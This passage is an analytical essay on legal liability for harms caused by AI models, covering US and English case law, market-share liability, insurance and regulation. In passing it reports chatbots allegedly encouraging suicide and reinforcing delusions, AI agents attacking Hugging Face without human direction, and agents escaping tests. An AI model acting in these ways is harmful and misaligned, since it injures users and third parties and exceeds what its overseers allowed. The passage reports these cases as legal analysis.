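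The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to an internet provider in *Cox v. Sony* (March 2026). Record companies had won a $1 billion jury verdict because Cox kept serving subscribers after being told they were repeatedly pirating music. An appeal court threw out the award but upheld part of the finding against Cox, which the Supreme Court then reversed. It held that a provider is liable for contributing to its customers' infringement only if it intended them to use the service to infringe. A plaintiff can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it, but not merely by showing that the provider knew about it.

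These cases favour developers of general models when someone else commits the wrong. A language model has far more lawful uses than a video recorder. Even a developer that detects repeated misuse by one customer could cite *Cox*, at least in a copyright case. These cases would give little help to an integrator that designs its product for an illegal use. AlienChat's altered prompts, as the Shanghai court understood them, are the kind of evidence of purpose that Grokster lost on.

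These cases apply less well to other claims. The cases interpret particular laws on copyright, terrorism and firearms, and Congress hasn't given AI developers protection like that of gun makers. They also concern responsibility for somebody else's wrong, whereas Garcia alleged that the app itself was defective and that her son had used it as its maker expected. If a video recorder electrocuted its owner, its maker couldn't defend itself by showing that the recorder also had lawful uses.

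A model may also contribute more to the wrong than a recorder does. A Betamax copied whatever programme its owner chose, but a model can write the malicious code itself and may choose the target. A court that regarded this as the developer's own conduct would have less reason to rely on *Sony*. Unlike the maker of a recorder, a developer that hosts its model can also monitor its use and refuse further requests, as an internet provider can to some extent. *Cox* suggests that this power alone doesn't make a company liable for contributing to infringement. It doesn't settle whether a careful company would have used the power, which is the usual question in a negligence case.

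### The claims against ChatGPT

Plaintiffs are now testing these ideas in several groups of cases against OpenAI, which makes both ChatGPT and the models it runs on. They therefore know whom to sue without having to show whether the model or the system was at fault, but they still have to identify a defect.

In February 2026, the California Superior Court in San Francisco coordinated twelve cases about ChatGPT, so they will go through the preliminary stages together. According to National Law Review, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, and that OpenAI released it without adequate safety testing. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* reports that the motion for coordination described eight of the cases, including five wrongful death claims over people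 aged 16 to 48. Coordinating the cases does not decide whether the allegations are true. OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a "software-based service", although the proceedings have "product liability" in their title.

Other plaintiffs are suing over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. In October, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three of these suits, arguing that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product, let alone a defective one (Field, 2026). The plaintiffs amended their complaints, and in November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too, arguing that established law doesn't recognise the claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

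The argument about factual information resembles the reasoning in the cases on video recorders and guns. Its strength will depend on what ChatGPT told the attacker and what it could have inferred from the conversation. A list of a gun's features is available in any gun shop, but the argument would be much weaker if the attacker had described a plan to kill people and then received help with it.

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. According to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), the core allegation is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. As with the private suits, OpenAI can still contest the allegations. But the state suits add a complaint about what the company told the public, which a court could find misleading without deciding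 whether software is a product.

### Proving that a model caused the harm

Even if a court accepts that ChatGPT is a product, plaintiffs must prove that a defect in it caused their injury. Courts usually ask first whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act or the product's defect (the "but for" test). They then ask whether something that happened in between, such as a deliberate crime, should shift legal responsibility away from the defendant.

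Mondaq, writing from the defence side, expects companies to blame earlier mental illness, other pressures in users' lives, and users who got around the safeguards. It compares the cases with those against tobacco and drug companies, where proof that a product raises a risk doesn't show that it caused a particular person's illness. Companies may also argue that nobody can identify the design choice behind a particular answer. National Law Review cites Amodei's admission that developers don't know exactly why a model produces certain words.

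That last argument is weaker than it looks, because a plaintiff can test a safeguard without understanding the model. Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, for example, found that adding a system prompt reduced harmful responses from 5.33% to 0.47%. Suppose a company had sold a similar model without such a prompt and it gave someone a harmful response. If the prompt never turned a safe response into a harmful one, and the conversation resembled those in the test, the chance that the prompt would have prevented the response is

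1 − 0.47 / 5.33 ≈ 91%.

Civil courts generally require proof only that something is more likely than not, so 91% would be more than enough. But the figure concerns only whether the model would have given the response. The plaintiff would still have to show that the response led to the injury, which may be much harder in a case of suicide.

In the Florida State cases, OpenAI can also argue that the attacker's own decision broke the chain of causation. American courts often accept this argument when the crime was deliberate, but not if the crime was the danger the defendant should have guarded against. Much therefore depends on whether OpenAI had a duty to guard against violence by its users.

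### The English knife maker

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers, academics and judges chaired by senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, has tried to answer such questions before many cases reach court. In July 2026 it published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues that covers harms nobody caused deliberately. The statement isn't binding, but lawyers expect it to influence judges.

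According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that England doesn't need a new liability regime for AI. Contracts will usually divide the risk between developers, integrators and business customers. Where no contract applies, an injured person will mostly have to prove negligence. Strict liability is generally limited to AI inside physical products such as cars, whereas the EU's revised Product Liability Directive also covers standalone software. The Law Commission is reviewing whether English law should change.

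The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce compares the developer of a general model with a manufacturer of knives, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The manufacturer knows some people will use its knives to hurt others, but a criminal's independent decision to do so will usually break the chain of causation. A developer is likewise unlikely to be liable for misuse unless its AI was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the AI, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for its developer to be liable.

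The reason for the last point is foreseeability. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* gives the example of a tool that helps radiologists read scans. Its maker may owe patients a duty of care if it should have known that the tool made dangerous mistakes that radiologists would struggle to notice. The developer of the general model underneath probably could not have foreseen that use among so many others. The integrator may then be liable to the people it harms but unable to recover the money from the developer.

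This reasoning is sound for a use that nobody thought to test, but less sound for a danger the developer has measured. OpenAI classified Astra as having reached a "Critical" level of cyber capability, and Anthropic counted how often Mythos 5.1 could exploit Firefox. After publishing such results, neither company could plausibly claim that its model's many other uses made that kind of misuse unforeseeable.

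A&O Shearman also doubts the comparison with knives, because misuse of a model could do much more serious and widespread harm. The taskforce thinks it "not impossible" that a developer could be liable for creating a source of danger if it released a model without suitable safeguards, knowing what harm the model could do, but expects such cases to be rare. There is some precedent in *Begum v. Maran* (2021), where the Court of Appeal held it arguable that a company owed a duty of care after selling a ship for scrap, knowing that it would probably go to a yard in Bangladesh with dangerous working practices. However, English courts are reluctant to recognise a duty to an unlimited number of strangers, and a developer with extensive safeguards might show that it had been careful enough.

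When a business presents a chatbot as speaking with its authority, the taskforce expects courts to hold that business, rather than the developer, mainly responsible for what the chatbot says. A Canadian tribunal had already taken this approach in 2024, in a case where Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to compensate him, without needing to ask who had built the chatbot.

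### Acts that nobody chose

The taskforce is much stricter about harm that AI causes when it acts autonomously. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce as saying that a developer, a deployer or both would be "highly likely" to be liable, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. A court would consider what the system could do, how much autonomy it had, and how closely people supervised it or should have supervised it. In the knife case, the criminal can bear the responsibility, but if an AI agent chooses the harmful act itself, there may be no such person, and nobody can sue the agent under English law.

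Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* discusses the statement alongside the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out without direct human instructions. If English law applied, OpenAI could not blame a criminal user and would probably have to argue that it could not have foreseen the attack. Any developer would find that argument difficult to make after July 2026, because everyone in the industry now knows that agents can break out of a test.

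The espionage campaign by the group GTG-1002 is a harder case. Anthropic estimates that its model did most of the work, so the knife comparison understates the model's contribution. But people directed the campaign, and their decision to attack would probably still break the chain of causation. The taskforce's two views would conflict more sharply if someone gave an agent a vague criminal goal and the agent chose the victim and the method. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce thinks courts may struggle to hold providers liable at high levels of autonomy without developing the law further, so "highly likely" may be too strong for the most autonomous agents.

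Evidence will often be a problem in these cases. If a company hasn't kept records of what its agent did, the taskforce thinks an English court could draw inferences against it. Experts could also rerun the system with different inputs or safeguards to see whether the harm would still occur.

Courts have also relaxed the "but for" test when nobody could satisfy it. In *Fairchild* (2002), workers had developed cancer after several employers negligently exposed them to asbestos, and doctors couldn't tell whose asbestos had caused it. The House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. English courts haven't extended this rule beyond personal injury, though some lawyers think they should. A hospital attacked by someone using several companies' models might want to rely on the rule, but would first have to show that each developer it sued had been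 careless.

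## Who can bear responsibility when models are interchangeable

A hospital that wins a lawsuit over a cyberattack may still get nothing if the developer it sued has no money. If the hospital can't find out whose model the attacker used, it may have nobody to sue.

Making a party responsible is useful if it discourages harm or compensates victims. How well it does either depends on whether the party could have foreseen the harm, could have prevented it, can be identified by the victim, and can pay. A company that could neither foresee nor prevent a harm can't respond to the threat of a lawsuit by being more careful. One that nobody can identify, or that has no money, has little reason to be careful, and victims can't get compensation from it. Meeting these conditions isn't the same as being morally to blame, since someone who can't pay for a harm can still be to blame for it.

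### How commoditisation weakens the four conditions

If each of ten models could be used in any of a thousand products, there are 10,000 possible pairings, and testing one gives limited information about the others. An integrator that changes models every few months may be relying on tests of a model it no longer uses. If a developer refuses a dangerous request, the customer may just go to another supplier. When several models could have written the same malicious code, it may be impossible to tell from the code which one did. Cheap models also let very small firms sell products that could do serious damage.

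| | Can it foresee the harm? | Can it prevent it? | Can the victim identify it? | Can it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Kinds of harm, but few particular uses | Less than before, as users can go elsewhere | Often not, if several models would do | The leaders usually can, small makers may not |
| Integrator | Less well after each change of model | Partly, through filters and limits on tools | Usually | Often not |
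| Deployer | Knows its customers but perhaps not the model | Partly, by limiting what the system can reach | Usually | An airline can, a small clinic may not |
| User | A criminal can, an ordinary customer often can't | Yes for deliberate misuse, less when an agent chooses the steps | Not easily, if he runs a model privately | Rarely, if the harm is large |

Sometimes no single company can prevent a harm, because each sees and controls only its own part of the system. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, imagine an employee who tells a workplace support chatbot that she feels overwhelmed. A database adds her recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A bought-in classifier labels her as being in crisis, and an open-weight model writes a response suited to a crisis. Her moment of stress becomes a formal report to her employer, although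 each component did roughly what its maker intended.

Interchangeable suppliers can also make harm easier to prevent. An airline with ten adequate models to choose from can reject any developer that won't share its test results. A small shop has less bargaining power and may not understand the results anyway.

### The cheapest way to avoid harm

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and precautions. One way to do this is to make the party that can avoid a harm most cheaply pay for it, since that party will then take precautions that cost less than the harm.

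Suppose 1,000 small firms build products on the same model for a year. Each has a 0.1% chance of causing $15 million of harm in that time, so their expected total harm is $15 million. The developer could prevent all of it with a one-time $2 million safeguard. Alternatively, each firm could prevent its own share with a $20,000 safeguard.

| Who installs the safeguard? | Total cost | Average harm prevented | Net benefit |
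|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Every firm | $20 million | $15 million | −$5 million |
| The developer | $2 million | $15 million | $13 million |

The developer is the cheapest avoider. If the law made the firms liable instead, they wouldn't pay the developer to install its safeguard, which would cost each of them $2,000. A firm that could pay for all the harm it caused would buy the safeguard, because it would save $15,000 in expected liability. But each of these firms has only $500,000 in assets and can't lose more than that, so its expected liability is 0.1% of $500,000, or $500.

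Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed this kind of case. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, L the harm and y the firm's assets. Society does best when the firm minimises

x + p(x) × L,

but a firm that is indifferent to risk and can't pay the full harm minimises

x + p(x) × y.

If a firm's assets (y) are smaller than the harm it could cause (L), the firm spends too little on care, and if its assets are small enough, it spends nothing. It may also take up an activity whose harm outweighs its benefits. In the example, a firm would need at least $2 million in assets before liability alone made the safeguard worth buying.

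Making the developer liable solves the problem if the developer can pay and firms don't switch to a cheaper model without the safeguard. Facing $15 million in expected claims, the developer spends $2 million on the safeguard and adds $2,000 to each firm's bill. If a rival offers an equally useful model without the safeguard for $2,000 less, a firm that switches takes on $500 of expected liability and still gains $1,500. Once half the firms have left, the developer has to charge the rest $4,000 each to recover the $2 million, which gives them more reason to leave. If they all leave, the average harm returns to $15 million and the developer has wasted the $2 million.

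The safeguard would still be worth its cost to society if only 134 firms used it, because without it they would cause just over $2 million of harm. But in a competitive market the developer has no way to keep those firms, and they may not be the ones most likely to cause harm.

The law could make the rival liable too, which works if courts can reach the rival and it has enough money to pay damages. If the 1,000 risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident is 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A rival with $1 million in assets would therefore expect to lose about $630,000, much less than the safeguard costs. A developer that publishes its weights from another country may be even harder to hold liable.

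### When nobody knows whose model it was

American courts have dealt with interchangeable products from unidentified makers before. In the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman sued drug companies, alleging that diethylstilbestrol (DES), which her mother had taken to prevent a miscarriage, had caused her tumour. The cancer linked to DES took at least 10 or 12 years to appear, and by then neither she nor the companies could tell who had made her mother's pills. About 200 companies had made the drug from an identical formula.

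She relied partly on *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man and nobody could tell whose shot hit him. The court held both liable unless one could clear himself. In *Sindell*, however, only five of about 200 companies were still in the appeal, so the maker of the pills might not have been among them. The court therefore adapted the rule. If a plaintiff sues companies that together had a substantial share of the market, each pays a share of her damages equal to its share of sales, unless it proves that it couldn't have made the pills. One company had already got out of the case by showing that it didn't make DES until after Sindell was born.

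Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, proposes applying the rule to AI. A hospital could then recover its losses from several developers without proving whose model the attacker had used. She points out that a few large companies dominate the industry and that their models are built in similar ways. She thinks the rule would suit harms that take years to appear, such as some from AI-assisted gene editing, and would encourage companies to keep track of their products. She acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to use it for anything except DES.

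The comparison fails mainly because models that can do the same job can differ greatly in risk. Suppose three models could have helped cause a $10 million loss, and the same proportion of each model's users ask for that kind of help.

| Model | Market share | Share of harmful requests it fulfils | Payment by market share | Payment weighted by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1% | $5 million | $0.2 million |
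| B | 30% | 10% | $3 million | $1.3 million |
| C | 20% | 100% | $2 million | $8.5 million |

Dividing liability by market share would make the most careful developer pay the most and the careless one pay the least. *Beyond Market Share Liability* (Rostron, 2004) proposes proportional shares for products that differ in risk, which would correct this. But a court would have to measure each model's risk with the harness the attacker probably used, and account for attackers' preference for model C. If C's weights are free to download, its developer may have no sales from which to calculate a share.

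When different companies host the same open weights, their copies of the model are as identical as DES pills. A victim then knows who developed the model but not who hosted it. Market-share liability therefore fits hosts better than developers, although identical weights carry different risks if one host monitors for misuse and another doesn't.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that ordinary rules of proof can reward a developer for releasing its weights, because victims then find it harder to show which model an attacker used. The *Sindell* rule would usefully counter this incentive. Developers would have to clear themselves, so one with records of every request would have an advantage over one that had released its weights and could no longer keep such records.

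A better answer for hosted models is to require those records. Nobody was at fault for failing to trace a pill across two decades, but a company that runs a model can log what the model does. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill that American states could adopt, would make developers keep logs and test results for at least six years. If a developer couldn't produce them, a court could assume they would have counted against the developer. Logs raise privacy concerns, and they don't exist for a model on somebody's own computer.

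Other harms can be traced to a company but not to particular victims. If a chatbot raised the rate of some injury among its users from 10 in a million to 15, it would have caused about a third of the injuries, but nobody could say which ones. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) suggests handling such cases as group claims, with proof and remedies for the group as a whole. The company could then pay for a third of the total harm, whereas in separate lawsuits every user might fail to show that the chatbot more likely than not caused their injury.

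### How contracts and insurance move the burden

Most companies in the chain use contracts to decide who will pay, long before any court case. According to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026), a developer may exclude liability for a customer's particular use and make the customer responsible for testing and oversight. The developer may also ask for an indemnity, a promise that the customer will reimburse it if someone sues.

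Large companies can negotiate these terms, but consumers mostly can't. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024, for example, limited its liability to the greater of $100 or the fees a user had paid in the previous 12 months. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that in the mid-20th century American courts stopped letting makers of physical goods rely on such disclaimers, but software disclaimers have largely survived.

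A contract doesn't bind outsiders, so a hospital attacked with a model can sue regardless of the terms the attacker accepted. An indemnity is also worth no more than the customer can pay. If one of the 1,000 firms promises to reimburse its developer for a $15 million claim, the promise is worth at most $500,000. Such a clause can shift costs onto a small firm without helping it prevent the harm. The Future of Life Institute's bill would therefore make indemnities that protect developers unenforceable.

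Insurance can supply the missing money, but firms with few assets have little reason to buy it. Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. Seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses he would never have to bear himself. The law can make cover compulsory. In the example of the 1,000 firms, full cover would cost each firm about $15,000 (before the insurer's expenses) if its model had no safeguard and almost nothing if it had one. The firms would then be willing to pay $2,000 more for the safer model, and the careless rival would lose its advantage.

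This depends on insurers knowing which model each firm uses. If they can't tell, they will charge every firm the same, and firms will again choose the cheaper model. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) also examines a rule that firms must have a minimum amount of assets to take part in a risky activity. Such a rule can exclude useful firms as well as reckless ones. A $15 million minimum would close all 1,000 firms, including those with a safe model.

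Shared models also create a problem for insurers. If the 1,000 firms' accidents are independent, an insurer covering all of them can expect about one $15 million claim a year and will rarely face more than four. If one flaw in the model could cause every accident at once, the average is the same, but each year there is a 0.1% chance of 1,000 claims totalling $15 billion. Clyde & Co calls this accumulation of claims a particular concern for insurers. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A small firm whose policy contains such a clause may be uninsured without realising it.

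Commoditisation could reduce insurers' losses from a single flaw. If the firms were spread evenly over ten unrelated models, a flaw in one would affect only 100 of them and cost at most $1.5 billion. The saving would be smaller if the developers had trained their models on one another's outputs, because the models might then share flaws.

### Deployers first

Some would hold deployers responsible first, because a deployer knows what the system is for, chose to use it, and is easy for the victim to find. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the English taskforce that compared developers with knife makers takes a similar view of businesses that use chatbots.

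Holding deployers responsible first suits harms that depend on the setting, such as an airline's promise of a refund. The airline can check the answer against its own policy, and it can pay. Like duties based on purpose, this approach still works when the model changes. It works badly in the example of the 1,000 firms, where the deployers can't pay for either the safeguard or the harm. It also does nothing about an attacker who uses a model directly, because there is no deployer to sue.

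### Developers first

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, argues that only frontier developers have access to the training data, test results and design choices that determine whether a model is safe. Its product liability bill would treat developers of the most capable models as manufacturers. Distributors and deployers that contributed to the harm could also be liable for the whole amount, and a court would then divide the cost among the defendants. A developer could avoid liability as a manufacturer by proving that someone else's substantial alteration caused the harm, unless it should have known that its release would allow the alteration. A developer that publishes a model's weights could therefore be liable for harm that results when someone else removes the safeguards.

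The institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) goes further and would make developers pay for catastrophes even if they had been careful. The Future of Life Institute's summary defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. This strict liability would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The institute reasons correctly that no victim or deployer could absorb or insure such a loss, but some developers couldn't either.

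Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for the harm its model did, while much of the benefit went to other people. If an open-weight model helps hospitals find more security flaws than it helps criminals exploit, releasing it may be worthwhile even though some attacks follow. A developer that had to pay for every attack but earned nothing from the hospitals might withhold it. Under negligence law, a court can weigh the hospitals' benefit when deciding whether the release was reasonable.

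Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, replies that developers are negligent only if they failed to take some precaution. If nobody yet knows how to prevent a dangerous behaviour, a developer that released the model anyway would not be liable. Ramakrishnan thinks this is wrong about negligence, because courts can treat releasing something too dangerous as careless in itself, as some have with drugs. Ramakrishnan seems right about the law, but Weil's worry remains if judges hesitate to decide which models are too dangerous to release.

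### Duties shared by capacity

In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, an explainer for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Brown (2023) proposes giving each party the duties it can perform. Some small companies that deal directly with customers lack the access or skill to correct a model, so they need information from its developer and a way to report problems. Lior applies a similar idea to liability, placing it on whoever had the most control over an AI agent. If several parties shared control, each could be liable for the whole amount.

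Basing duties on capacity reflects how the work is divided better than a rule that always starts with the same party. In the workplace chatbot, for instance, the classifier's maker could publish its rate of false alarms, and the employer could require a person to read each case before filing a report. But a company may not know what its duties were until a court has examined everyone else's role, and each company may assume that another will act. Specific duties in a statute, like those in the EU's AI Act, reduce this uncertainty but can't anticipate every arrangement.

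### Prior regulation

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence is the best basis for lawsuits over general models. He would make it easier to prove when a model encourages a user's suicide or does something that would be a crime if a person did it. The victim could then take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer had been careless, though the developer could still defend itself. Negligence also covers cases that product liability law may miss because nobody has sold anything, such as a model that escapes during an internal test.

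Even so, he concludes that liability can't be the main safeguard against the largest risks. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of harm. The amounts in the last two columns follow from his figures.

| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Average harm to society | Developer's average loss if liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
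| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive measures are best for society, but under strict liability the developer does best with the basic ones, which cost it $60 million in total, compared with $75 million for the advanced measures and $205 million for the comprehensive ones. Negligence law can improve on this, because a developer that meets the legal standard of care pays no damages. If courts require the advanced measures, the developer will take them, because it will then pay only the $50 million cost of the measures themselves, which is less than the $60 million total for the basic ones.

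Ramakrishnan says that negligence also gives the developer a significant incentive to take the comprehensive measures. His figures don't support this if the developer cares only about money. Even with no safety measures, the developer expects to lose only $100 million, so the fear of damages can't justify spending $200 million. Negligence would be even less effective for a small developer with a dangerous model. His figures therefore support prior regulation more strongly than his own reading of them suggests.

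He gives two further reasons why liability falls short. A company that investigates its model's dangers creates evidence that its victims can use in court, so the threat of lawsuits may discourage the research that everyone else relies on. And a company that already expects one disaster to bankrupt it has little to lose from another, so it may take greater risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. Extra damages against developers that failed to investigate and personal liability for their directors would help, but he doubts that these would be enough. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs, with independent experts or officials checking their work.

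In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, because dangerous capabilities hadn't yet appeared. He now thinks they are appearing. Regulation that applies before harm occurs doesn't depend on a developer's wealth or on a victim's ability to trace the model. But somebody has to know what to require, and a regulator can't inspect a company it can't reach. The 1,000 firms could also switch to a model from outside the regulator's jurisdiction, unless it controlled which models they may use.

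### Checks where the harm would happen

Some measures work whichever model someone used, because they apply to the last step before the harm. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Banks can delay an unusual payment and call the customer. A hospital can require a second person to approve any change to a patient's dose, whether a doctor or an AI system proposed it.

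Suppose that all the harm done by the 1,000 firms' products consisted of fraudulent payments, and that every payment passed through one of ten banks. If each bank could stop half the fraud in its payments with a check that cost $100,000, the banks would prevent $7.5 million of harm for $1 million. That is the same return per dollar as the developer's safeguard, which prevents $15 million of harm for $2 million. The firms also couldn't avoid the check by changing models. The banks have money and regulators already know who they are, so they meet the conditions that small integrators often fail.

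Such checks work only when the harm depends on a later step that someone can inspect. Making a virus can require an order from a DNA manufacturer, and there are far fewer manufacturers than people who might ask a model about viruses. But when a chatbot encourages someone to harm himself, it does so in a private conversation, with no later step to inspect. Checks also delay legitimate payments and orders, and attackers will look for the bank or manufacturer that doesn't check. Requiring all of them to check would prevent a careful bank from losing customers to a careless one.

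A government could set up a fund to compensate victims whom no check protects, without having to establish whose model was responsible. The United States has compensated people injured by certain vaccines in this way since 1988, using a tax on each dose. A fund for AI could collect a similar charge from companies that host or sell models. It would collect nothing for models that people download for free, and if every company paid the same rate, it would not reward safeguards. Charging less for models that pass independent tests would reward careful developers, but someone would have to run those tests.
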